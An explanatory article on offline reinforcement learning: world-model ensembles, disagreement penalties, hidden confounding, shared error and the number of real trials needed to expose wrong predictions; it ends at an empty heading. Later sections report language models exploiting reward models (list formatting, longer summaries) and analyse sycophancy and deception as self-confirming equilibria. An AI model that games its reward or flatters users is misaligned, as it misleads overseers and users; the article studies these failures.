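# Testing offline-learned models with small amounts of real interaction

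## What offline-learned models are and how they become confidently wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. At each step, the program observes its situation, or *state*, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, to collect more reward. Mistakes made during learning only waste computing time in a board game, but they can harm people on a hospital ward or a public road. *Offline reinforcement learning* avoids these mistakes by learning from a fixed set of records. These records, called *offline data*, contain states, actions and outcomes from before the learner could choose any action. Examples include treatment records, pricing logs and sensor readings from cars with human drivers.

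An offline learner never acts, so it can't correct its errors by observing the results of its actions. If its records are misleading, the error remains until somebody tries its recommendations in the real world, which may not happen until full deployment. Taking a small number of real actions first, at points where an error in the model would matter, can test the model with less at stake. How well this works depends on the kind of error, and some kinds can't be detected from the records at all.

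### World models, ensembles and the disagreement penalty

One way to use offline data is to train a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. The learner can then practise in this model for as long as its designers like, and it may find better behaviour than any in the recordings. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) took recordings of a simulated robot learning to run, changed the reward to favour jumping, and trained a policy inside a model of those recordings. The policy scored about 4,017 on the new task, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the recordings.

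The snag is that a model tends to be least accurate far from its training data, and a policy that maximises predicted reward will drift to wherever the predictions err on the high side. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, discuss this under the name of model exploitation. The usual defence is to train several models for the same task, an *ensemble*, and to distrust predictions on which they differ. The members start from different random settings, so they tend to agree where records are plentiful and to scatter where records are thin. A *disagreement penalty* turns the scatter into a deduction:

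$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ measures the spread of the ensemble's predictions, and the designer chooses $\lambda$ to set the strength of the penalty. Suppose the models predict an average reward of 10 for one action, with individual predictions from 4 to 16, and an average of 8 for another, with predictions from 7.8 to 8.2. If $u$ is the highest prediction minus the lowest and $\lambda$ is 1, the penalised values are −2 and 7.6, so the learner takes the second action.

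Methods compute $u$ differently. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest difference between any two members' reward predictions, much as in the example. Kidambi and colleagues use the largest gap between any two members' predictions of the next state. If the gap exceeds a threshold, they treat the action as unknown and send the simulated learner to a dead end with a low reward. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for its own output. Strictly speaking, this is not disagreement between members, though the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods in this style as penalising disagreement. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to ensemble-based uncertainty estimates as established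 practice.

Yu and colleagues also prove that if $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, then, with a suitable $\lambda$, a policy's penalised score in the model never exceeds its real score. They add that this guarantee does not cover the $u$ they compute in practice. The penalty therefore depends on spread being a good stand-in for error, which requires the members to err in different directions. But the members have a lot in common. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), for instance, uses a pool of 100 world models, all trained in separate runs on the same offline dataset. If that dataset is misleading about some action, all 100 will probably be wrong about it in the same direction. Such a *shared error* causes no disagreement and so draws no penalty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*,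 prove for panels of automated judges that shared error cannot be identified from the members' outputs alone without further assumptions.

### Observing an action and choosing it

A dataset can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the example of medical records listing each patient's treatment and outcome. The doctor chose the treatment partly for reasons that weren't recorded, such as early warning signs or clinical intuition, and these same factors affected the patient's chance of recovery. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, describe a driver who can tell that a road is slippery when the car's sensors cannot. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action someone took and its outcome. Standard offline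 methods assume there are none, as the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

Hidden confounders can make an action's success rate in past records differ from the rate a planner would get by choosing that action. Statisticians write P(success | A) for the success rate among cases in which somebody happened to take action A, and P(success | do(A)) for the rate that would follow if an outsider imposed A regardless of the case. A planner needs P(success | do(A)), but records of past practice, called *observational data*, yield only P(success | A) on their own. *Interventional data* give P(success | do(A)) directly because they record the outcomes of actions chosen independently of any hidden factor, either by an experimenter or by chance.

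Both rates are averages over the hidden factor, and Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, write out where they part. If $d$ stands for the hidden factor and the records contain nothing else about the case,

$$P(\text{success}\mid A) = \sum_d P(\text{success}\mid A,d)\,P(d\mid A)$$

$$P(\text{success}\mid do(A)) = \sum_d P(\text{success}\mid A,d)\,P(d)$$

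The two sums use the same success rates but different weights. The observational rate weights each kind of case by its share of the cases that got A, while the interventional rate weights it by its share of all cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a service handles each case with one of two actions, A or B. Half the cases are easy and half are hard. The operators can usually tell which is which, but the record doesn't include difficulty.

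| Action | Success in easy cases | Success in hard cases | Share of easy cases that got it | Share of hard cases that got it | Success rate in the records | Success rate if every case gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 25% | 65% | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 35% | 95% | about 65% | 70% |

Suppose there are 2,000 easy cases and 2,000 hard ones. The operators used A in 1,300 easy cases and 100 hard ones. It succeeded in 1,235 of the easy cases and 25 of the hard ones, for a total of 1,260 successes in 1,400 attempts, or 90%. They used B in the remaining 700 easy cases and 1,900 hard ones. It succeeded in 560 of the easy cases and 1,140 of the hard ones, for a total of 1,700 successes in 2,600 attempts, or about 65%.

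If every case got A, the easy half would succeed at 95% and the hard half at 25%, for an average of 60%. If every case got B, the rates would be 80% and 60%, for an average of 70%. The recorded rate for A is therefore 30 points too high and the rate for B about 5 points too low, which reverses their ranking. This happens because about 93% of the cases that got A were easy, compared with 27% of those that got B. One extra column recording difficulty would have let an analyst compare the actions on cases of the same difficulty.

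A world model trained on these records will predict a 90% success rate for A and 65% for B, which accurately summarizes the records. A policy based on those predictions will always use A. The operators succeeded in 74% of cases (2,960 of 4,000), so a manager who hands the service over to the learned policy will expect the success rate to rise to 90%, but it will fall to 60%. Always using B would work better than always using A, but not as well as the operators, who can see how difficult each case is and act on it.

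More records of the same kind only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. A actually trails by 10 points, but in the 4,000 records it leads by 24.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 27. With 40 records in the same proportions, the interval would run from just above 0 to about 49, and a sensible analyst would hesitate. With 400,000, it would run from 24.4 to 24.9. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos call ordinary model-learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in such settings, which in statistics means that the estimate does not converge on the right value however much data is added. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) likewise reports that adding good-quality offline data does not help when key factors are hidden from the learner.

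The disagreement penalty doesn't help either. If each member of an ensemble trains on a random resample of the 4,000 records, the predictions will have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for A and about 0.9 for B. Using these values as $u$ makes the deduction slightly larger for B, so raising $\lambda$ increases A's lead.

No analysis of the old records alone can reveal the error, because a different world could have produced the same records. Suppose all cases were alike, A succeeded 90% of the time and B 65%, and the operators chose A at random for 35% of cases. That world would produce the same pattern of actions and outcomes, but A would be the better choice there. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) construct two such worlds, which fit the same records but have different best actions. They call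 the resulting uncertainty "delphic" and show that it remains with infinite data, even if the environment contains no randomness. Some methods can recover the right answer from confounded records, including those proposed by Venkatesh and Malikopoulos and by Liao and colleagues. These methods need additional information, such as a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one, plus assumptions about how the two relate. The service in the example has no such variable.

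The reversal can also happen when one action is better in every condition. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives an example with two actions and two hidden conditions. The better action succeeds 1/2 of the time in the good condition and 1/4 of the time in the bad one, while the worse action succeeds 1/3 and 1/6 of the time. Past operators used the better action only in the bad condition and the worse action only in the good one, so in the records the better action succeeds 1/4 of the time and the worse one 1/3.

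Linial and colleagues also point out that D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for testing offline methods, contains no hidden confounding by construction. Yu and colleagues and Kidambi and colleagues both tested on D4RL, so their good 2020 scores are no evidence that a disagreement penalty can handle records like the operators'. It is hard to determine how much confounding a typical real dataset contains, for the reason the two worlds illustrate.

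Fresh trials can expose the error. If operators assign A at random to cases as they arrive, its success rate will settle near 60%, far below the predicted 90%. A real action taken to test a prediction is a *probe*, and how the cases are chosen matters as much as the probe itself. If the operators pick the cases themselves, they will mostly pick easy ones, and the observed success rate will again be about 90%.

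### Other sources of shared error

A whole set of models can also go wrong together for reasons other than hidden confounding. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies models that simulate people's answers to questions in different countries, and finds that 58% of the variance in their errors is common to all the simulators. These are not world models for planning, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. In the same study, correcting each question with a small amount of real data, answers from seven countries, cut the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. Whether fresh trials would help in other settings depends on where the shared error comes from.

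The models can only extrapolate in situations that never occur in the records. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot on two datasets of equal size. The policy learned from a partly trained policy's data scored 3,663, while the one learned from random movements scored 1,001. The disagreement penalty is best suited to this problem because the ensemble members' predictions often diverge in unfamiliar situations, though they may also all extrapolate the same way. Fresh trials reveal the error only in the situations they reach.

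A model class can be too simple to represent the truth. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) gives the example of several linear models fitted to a curved boundary. They form a majority with a shared bias, whereas many models with different biases would do no harm. A new trial reveals the misfit wherever the curve and the line are far apart. Comparing the predictions with held-out old records would often reveal it too. Retraining the same kind of model on the new results will not remove the bias.

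The outcome measure may be flawed. Suppose the operators had logged a success whenever a customer stopped complaining, including customers who had given up. Every model would learn the inflated success rate, and new trials recorded on the same form would reproduce it, so more trials would not help. A second measure could reveal the flaw, but relying on a single imperfect one creates another problem. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in such a measure enters the measured error of every model at once, so it looks exactly like an error the models share. Two measures with independent errors make it possible to separate the noise from the shared error.

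Finally, the environment may have changed since the records were made. Liao and colleagues distinguish a change in the mix of cases from a change in how well the actions work. If the learner can see what kind of case it faces, a new mix doesn't change the best action for each kind. If the kind depends on an unrecorded factor, a new mix can change which action the learner should choose. If easy cases rose from half of the total to 80%, A would succeed in 81% of all cases and B in 76%, so A would become the right choice for everyone even though neither action worked any differently. Fresh trials reveal this because they sample the cases arriving now, but their results also go out of date if the mix shifts again.

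## Why agreement among models does not show that they are right

Agreement among models trained on the same records shows that the random differences in their training hardly affect the prediction. A short calculation shows how weak this agreement is as evidence that the prediction is right when the models also share an error.

### The shared part and the own part of an error

Take $J$ models that predict the same quantity, and write the error of model $j$ as

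$$e_j = c + u_j$$

The shared part $c$ is the same for every model, and the own part $u_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. Both vary from one action or situation to the next. Assume each part averages zero, all the parts are independent, and every own part has the same variance, $\mathrm{Var}(u)$. Afrin and Shihab use this split for panels of automated judges, but the algebra doesn't depend on what the models predict.

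If a planner averages the $J$ predictions, the own parts partly cancel and the shared part stays at full size. The error of the average therefore has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Now measure disagreement $D$ as the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The distance for model $j$ is $(c + u_j) - (c + \bar u) = u_j - \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average own part. The shared part has dropped out, and the expected disagreement is

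$$E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Some numbers make the consequences easier to see.

| Variance of the shared part | Variance of each own part | Number of models | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 1.002 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Five models with a shared error disagree exactly as much as five models without one, but their average has 51 times the error variance. The average's typical error is about 1.0 (the square root of 1.02), while the typical spread of the predictions is about 0.28, so anyone who treats the spread as the error will underestimate it by a factor of about 3.6. Adding 45 more models barely improves the average. In the bottom row, each model is as inaccurate as those in the top row, but the errors are independent. These models disagree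 eleven times as much, yet their average is far more accurate, so a disagreement penalty would deduct more from the better prediction.

The resampled models in the worked example show the same pattern. Their predictions for A have a spread of less than one point but are centered 30 points too high.

The assumption that the two parts are independent may not hold in practice. Both may be larger in situations that the records cover thinly, and disagreement is then an indirect sign of shared error. This is probably a large part of why disagreement penalties often work. Disagreement is no longer a sign of shared error when that error occurs in situations that the records cover well, as in the example.

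A planner also makes shared error more harmful because it picks the action with the highest predicted value, and that prediction may be highest partly because its error is large. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for a panel of judges that scores $K$ candidates. If the errors of the average score are normally distributed with variance $v$, the winning score exceeds the winner's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. For 100 candidates, the bound is about 3.1 for the five models with a shared error and 0.4 for the five without one.

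Overstating both actions by the same amount does not change which one the policy chooses. If the records had overstated both A and B by 30 points, the operators' manager would have expected too much, but the policy would still have used B, the better action. In the example, the policy chooses the wrong action because the two errors differ by about 35 points, which is more than B's true lead of 10.

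### Why no statistic of the predictions can recover the shared part

No cleverer statistic of the models' outputs would pick up the shared error either. Afrin and Shihab's proof of this, mentioned in the previous section, takes only a few lines. Leaving constant offsets aside, each prediction is the sum of the true quality $q$, the shared error and the own error:

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

Choose any amount $h$, which may differ from one candidate to the next as long as it averages zero. Add it to the quality and subtract it from the shared error:

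$$r_j = (q + h) + (c - h) + u_j$$

The predictions are the same as before, and so is anything an analyst could compute from them, including their mean, their spread and the correlations between models. But the shared error and the true quality have each changed by $h$, in opposite directions. The predictions therefore determine only the sum $q + c$, not $q$ and $c$ separately.

In the running example, predictions near 90% for A are equally consistent with two cases: the true rate is 90% and the models share no error, or the true rate is 60% and they all overestimate it by 30 points. Training 500 more models on the same records would not help tell these cases apart.

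To check whether models that agree are right, an analyst needs either an extra assumption or a reference from outside the ensemble. Which reference works depends on the source of the error. Held-out records are enough to detect error from a model class that is too simple. Detecting hidden confounding requires cases in which the action was chosen at random, because the operators' unrecorded reasons shaped the held-out records too.

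A second model may be an unreliable standard for checking the first, even if it comes from another developer. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges that came from different model families and that they had kept out of their panels. The judges' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been poor at ranking the open-ended answers by quality, and the scores don't show which one.

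### How much error a set of language models shares

Usually nobody can measure the split, because nobody knows the truth. *Wrong Together* uses survey questions for which real people's answers are available. Six language models from four families answered 60 questions in the role of randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries, and the paper compared their answers with those of real respondents to two large international surveys. An estimate counted as invalid if its error clearly exceeded 10 percentage points after an allowance for sampling noise, valid if the error clearly fell within that margin, and unresolved otherwise.

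Errors shared by the simulators made up 58% of error variance (95% confidence interval 53% to 65%). About two-thirds of that shared part was also constant across countries, as when all six simulators overstate support for an answer by the same amount in Russia, Kenya and Japan. Such an error cancels when a researcher compares two countries. If the theory is right, disagreement should therefore be a better warning sign for comparisons between countries than for estimates about a single country, which can be tested.

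For comparisons, the simulators disagreed more on a randomly chosen invalid estimate than on a randomly chosen valid one 87% of the time. For single-country estimates, the figure was 71%, and guessing would give 50%. In a secondary analysis of the full distribution of answers on questions with ordered options, the simulators shared 94% of their error variance, and the figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

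Even for comparisons, disagreement among models was a weak filter. If researchers had sent the 20% most disputed comparisons to human respondents and kept the simulated answers for the rest, the share of resolved simulated estimates that were invalid, meaning off by more than 10 points, would have fallen only from 63.7% to 54.8%. About half of the comparisons that passed the filter were unresolved, so they could have been right or wrong.

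The correction described in the previous section did more with a modest amount of real data. It used real answers from seven countries to cut the average error in the other five by a third. For each answer option, it subtracted the simulators' average error, which shifted all six simulators' estimates for that option by the same amount and left their disagreement unchanged. Someone looking only at the disagreement could not have told that the estimates had improved.

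Two further checks suggest that the correction worked for the expected reason. Subtracting offsets that belonged to other questions raised the error from 19.4 to 24.6 percentage points. The correction also helped more when a larger proportion of a question's error was the same in all seven calibration countries. It reduced the error by 12.3 points for the third of questions where that proportion was highest, and by 1.9 points for the third where it was lowest.

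All of these tests used surveys that were already complete, so nobody has shown that the method would work on a new one. The shared part of the error can also be much larger when the records are confounded. In the running example, it accounts for more than 99.9% of the expected squared error in a resampled model's prediction for A. Comparing the two actions doesn't help there in the way that comparing countries does. The operators steered easy cases to A and away from B, so the same hidden factor inflated one rate and depressed the other. Because the errors have opposite signs, subtracting one rate from the other adds their sizes together.

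### Making the ensemble more diverse

One response is to build ensembles whose members have less in common. Researchers have tried this with *reward models*, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's outputs. Developers then train the language model to earn higher scores, so it tends to learn to exploit errors in those scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five base models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of data, with a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point or less. They diverged on the outputs of a language model trained against one of them, and reward models from different pretraining runs diverged more than those from the same run.

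This diversity helped in one test, in which the reward models picked the best of many candidate summaries. A larger reward model then compared the winners with summaries from the original language model. The winners scored higher in 85.3% of cases when picked by a typical single model, 87.3% by an ensemble of five with the same pretraining, and 90% by an ensemble of five with separate pretraining.

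Using an ensemble of reward models did not stop the exploitation. After training against the most diverse ensemble, a chat assistant put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. A summarising model doubled the length of its summaries. Another, trained for factual accuracy, learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave high scores to these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same way.

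Those reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Newer measurements by Afrin and Shihab also suggest that judges' errors overlap. Averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would have. If further judges overlapped to the same degree, an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. These figures may overstate the overlap, because the reference was another imperfect learned judge. In a separate test on mathematics problems, though, a five-judge panel chose slightly better answers than single judges and overstated the answers' quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five scores chose reliably better answers than the plain average.

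How much diversity among models helps depends on what caused their shared error. Varying the random seed or the architecture removes errors caused by that choice, but it doesn't change the records the models learn from. In the running example, a lookup table, a decision tree and a neural network would all converge on 90% for A.

Designers can also make the members disagree more, for example by adding random noise to each one. In the five-model ensemble, raising the variance of the members' own errors from 0.1 to 1 raises the expected disagreement from 0.08 to 0.8. The extra disagreement is unrelated to where the shared error is large, even though it makes the uncertainty estimate look more appropriately cautious. It also makes the average slightly less accurate, raising its error variance from 1.02 to 1.2.

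A new model would be useful only if it were trained on different information. Records from another service, where staff had logged the difficulty of each case or assigned actions by rota, would produce a model that disagreed with the others about A for a good reason. The gain would come from the new records, which are an outside reference in the sense of the identification argument.

### Varying the hidden confounder

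Pace and colleagues use a more targeted kind of diversity. They train a set of models that each contain a hidden variable and that explain the same records in different ways. Each model infers a probable value for the hidden variable from a patient's recorded history, then uses that value and the visible state to predict both the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome. The models differ in how many dimensions the hidden variable has, from 1 to 16, and in how widely it is assumed to vary.

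All of the models must fit the recorded behaviour, but they can differ over what would happen if somebody chose treatments without access to the hidden variable. The variance of those predictions measures the delphic uncertainty introduced in the previous section:

$$u_d(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w(s,a)\big)$$

Here $w$ indexes the models, and $Q_w(s,a)$ is the long-run reward that model $w$ predicts after action $a$ in state $s$. Pace and colleagues show that the total variance of a prediction splits into this term, a term for randomness in the environment, and a term for the limited amount of data. Their learner subtracts $\lambda u_d$ from an action's estimated value, in the same way as an ordinary disagreement penalty.

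In the running example, we can find the full range of success rates that fit the records by counting. The operators used A in 1,400 of the 4,000 cases and succeeded in 1,260 of those. Nobody knows how the other 2,600 cases would have gone with A. If all of them had failed, A's overall success rate would be 31.5%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 96.5%. The same reasoning puts B between 42.5% and 77.5%. The possible rates for A span 65 percentage points, while the estimates from an ordinary ensemble would differ by less than one point.

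The range for A is wider than the range for B, so a penalty on width pushes the learner towards B. If the learner starts from the recorded rates and subtracts $\lambda$ times the width of each range, B scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.82. B is the right choice here. But the previous section also described a world with the same records in which operators chose at random and A really succeeds 90% of the time. With the same penalty, the learner would choose B there too and lose about 25 points. The penalty makes the learner cautious about actions whose recorded rates could have been distorted by confounding, but it doesn't detect whether they were.

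This caution worked well in a simulation of sepsis treatment in intensive care. The simulated doctor knew whether each patient was diabetic, but the records omitted it. In one setting, the doctor was up to 46 times as likely to choose a given treatment for one kind of patient as for the other, compared with 13 times for A in the running example. On a scale from 0 to 100, a policy trained by direct interaction with the simulator scored 67.8. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, scored 31.1, and simple imitation of the doctor scored 38.5. Adding the delphic penalty to conservative Q-learning raised its score to 54.9, closing about two-thirds of the gap to direct interaction.

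The uncertainty was also highest where it should have been, for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in the simulator. But performance depended heavily on the form of the penalty. A variant that ruled out actions above a fixed level of delphic uncertainty scored 24.6, worse than the method with no penalty.

Pace and colleagues also tried the method on records of more than 33,000 real stays in intensive care, removing up to 14 variables such as age and diagnosis. With all 14 removed, their policy scored 62.2, against 59.3 for conservative Q-learning. The two policies scored about the same, 67.6 and 68.2 respectively, when no variables were removed. These scores are estimates calculated from the records with the missing variables restored, and neither policy was used to treat patients.

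The method requires someone to decide which hidden variables are plausible, and that decision may be wrong. Suppose the designers of the service's model only considered worlds in which A would have succeeded in at least 80% of the cases that actually got B. In every such world that fits the records, A's overall success rate is between 83.5% and 96.5%. That range excludes the true rate of 60% and lies entirely above the range for B. The models would differ only moderately, and they would all be wrong about which action is better.

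In sensitivity analysis, an older approach, an expert states the largest plausible influence of the hidden factor on past choices. Pace and colleagues avoid setting that number directly, but their range of hidden variables, model design and value of $\lambda$ limit it in a similar but less visible way. In the sepsis test, the uncertainty estimate levelled off at about ten models, which shows only that ten were enough to represent the family they had chosen. The test also favoured the method, because the simulator contained a single hidden factor that stayed fixed for each patient, much like the hidden variable inside the models. Pace and colleagues say that the best way to approximate the full set of compatible worlds remains an open question.

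### Why ordinary use may never correct the error

If the old records can't reveal the error, everyday operation might. Whether it does depends on the direction of the error.

In the running example, a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, starts with A. It expects to succeed in 90% of cases but succeeds in about 60%, so every batch of cases gives it evidence that its estimate is too high. If the agent adds the new results to the 1,400 old ones for A, though, it needs about 6,400 more cases before its estimate for A falls below its estimate for B. It then switches to B and stays with it, which does better than the records suggested.

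Records can also make an action look worse than it is. Suppose another service also has equal numbers of easy and hard cases. Action C succeeds in 60% of cases of either kind, while action D succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, or 70% overall. The operators used D only for hard cases, so its recorded rate is 50%, while the recorded rate for C is correct at 60%. A greedy agent will choose C every time. C will succeed at the predicted rate, so further operation will give the agent no reason to reconsider D.

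Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, which are right about everything it can observe from that choice and wrong only about the action it never takes. A disagreement penalty makes this outcome more likely because it lowers the value of actions with few examples in the records, giving the agent even less reason to try them.

A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a broader idea, which the economists Esponda and Pouzo developed for agents whose models can't represent the truth. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply it to AI systems. Let $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ be the distribution that the agent's model predicts when its parameters are $\theta$. An action $a$ is an equilibrium if it is the best choice under some belief about $\theta$ that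 gives weight only to values which minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data that $a$ produces. In a self-confirming equilibrium the fit is perfect, but a Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only the best fit available among the agent's models, so the agent may be wrong even about the action it keeps taking.

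Xu and colleagues also prove a version of the point about untried actions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between honesty and a deception that might be caught. If the agent never deceives, all the estimates its model allows for the risk of being caught fit its experience equally well. This ignorance is harmless because honesty is the better choice, but in the service with C and D, the same kind of ignorance loses 10 points.

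Their main example concerns *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose human raters approve of a sycophantic answer with probability $p_S$ and of an honest one with probability $p_H$. The agent's model has a single parameter: it assumes that sycophancy earns approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$. It therefore can't represent a world in which raters usually approve of both. If a share $\pi$ of the agent's answers are sycophantic, the best-fitting value is

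$$\theta^* = \pi p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and the agent prefers sycophancy whenever $\theta^*$ is above 0.5.

If $p_S = 0.6$ and $p_H = 0.8$, honesty is better rewarded. But an agent that is always sycophantic learns $\theta^* = 0.6$, concludes that honesty would earn approval only 40% of the time, and stays sycophantic. An agent that is always honest learns $\theta^* = 0.2$ and stays honest. Both habits are equilibria, and the agent's starting habit determines which one it ends up with. If the two probabilities are instead 0.4 and 0.3, neither habit is stable, because each produces data that make the other look better, so the agent keeps alternating between them.

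Trying the neglected action isn't always enough. With the first set of numbers, if the sycophantic agent answers honestly 10% of the time, honesty succeeds in 80% of those trials. Yet the agent's best-fitting parameter is still 0.56, because one parameter has to account for both kinds of answer and most of the data come from sycophantic ones. The agent changes its conclusion only when more than a quarter of its answers are honest. A model with a separate parameter for each action would reach the right conclusion from far fewer trials.

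Xu and colleagues argue from this analysis that sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception in language models are "structural necessities" that follow from flawed internal models. They also argue that safety depends more on which beliefs a system can hold than on the size of its rewards. They conclude that developers should constrain those beliefs as well as adjust the rewards.

The theorems support a weaker claim. They show that when the approval rates are 60% and 80%, either sycophancy or honesty can persist. Sycophancy is the only stable outcome when $p_S$ is above 0.5 and $p_H$ is below it, but in that case the raters prefer sycophantic answers, and an agent with a perfect model would give them too. Rewards also matter a great deal in this theory, since honesty is the only stable outcome when $p_H$ is above 0.5 and $p_S$ is below it. The results also depend on the one-parameter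 model, which Xu and colleagues offer as a simple representative of many possible flaws. They do not show that a large language model confuses honesty with agreement in this way.

They also report behavioural experiments on six language models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, and say that the pattern of safe and unsafe behaviour matches their predictions. Such experiments can show that a system acts as if it held a belief of the assumed form, but not that it actually holds one, because a different learning rule could produce the same behaviour. The case for self-confirming error in offline-learned policies doesn't depend on whether the models hold such beliefs, since misleading records and a habit of taking the action that looks best are enough to keep the agent from ever trying D.

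## How many real trials it takes to expose an error

In the service with actions C and D, making the agent try D would expose its mistake. About 37 randomly assigned cases would usually be enough to show that D succeeds more often than the 50% success rate in the records. That number depends on the size of the error, how much outcomes vary from case to case, and how sure the tester wants to be, but not on the size of the old dataset.

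### Testing a single prediction

Suppose a model predicts the average outcome of an action, and a tester tries the action in $n$ randomly chosen cases. The tester rejects the prediction if the observed average falls too far below it. Statisticians call the probability of rejecting a correct prediction by chance $\alpha$, and the probability of failing to reject a wrong one by chance $\beta$. The test's *power* is the probability of catching a wrong prediction, $1-\beta$. A common choice is $\alpha$ = 5% and a power of 80%.

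If a single outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ outcomes has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. To limit false alarms to $\alpha$, the tester sets the rejection line $z_\alpha$ of these standard deviations below the prediction, where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. To reach the desired power, the true average must lie another $z_\beta$ standard deviations below that line. The gap between prediction and truth has to cover both distances, so

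$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

With the usual choices, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842, so $(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$ is about 6.2. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials required.

For a success rate $p$, the variance $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$. In the running example, this is 0.09 at the predicted rate for A (90%) and 0.24 at the true rate (60%). Using the first variance to calculate the false-alarm rate and the second to calculate the detection rate gives about 9 trials, but the normal approximation is poor for so few. An exact binomial calculation gives 13 trials, with the tester rejecting the prediction if four or more fail. The tester then has a 3.4% chance of wrongly rejecting the prediction if A's true rate is 90%, and an 83% chance of catching the error if it is 60%. If A's true rate were 85%, the gap would be 5 points instead of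 30 and the test would take about 250 trials.

More records wouldn't reduce the number of real trials needed. The success rate in 13 trials has a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 0.8 points for the recorded rate for A. Collecting 100 times as many records would shrink the 0.8 points to 0.08 but wouldn't change the 14 points.

A more general formula works for any kind of outcome. Let $P$ be the distribution of outcomes that the model predicts and $Q$ the true one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which came up in the previous section as a measure of misfit, is

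$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

It measures how much evidence against $P$ an average trial provides. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, consider tests that the tester can read after every trial and that are certain to reject a false prediction eventually. They prove that any such test with a false-alarm probability of at most $\delta$ needs, on average, at least

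$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

trials. For A, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. With $\delta$ at 5%, the minimum is 9.6 trials. For a true rate of 85%, the divergence is 0.012 and the minimum is 245. When the gap is small, the divergence is roughly the squared gap divided by $2\sigma^2$, so both formulas tell the tester the same thing.

If the model rules out something that happens, the divergence is infinite and a single trial can be enough to expose the error. One action may therefore refute a model of a machine that behaves almost deterministically, while a model of patients or customers takes many trials to refute. Recording more about each outcome can also reduce the number of trials needed, and it never lowers the divergence. For example, a tester can check more against a world model that predicts the whole next state than against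 a predicted success rate.

### Exposing an error and finding the better action

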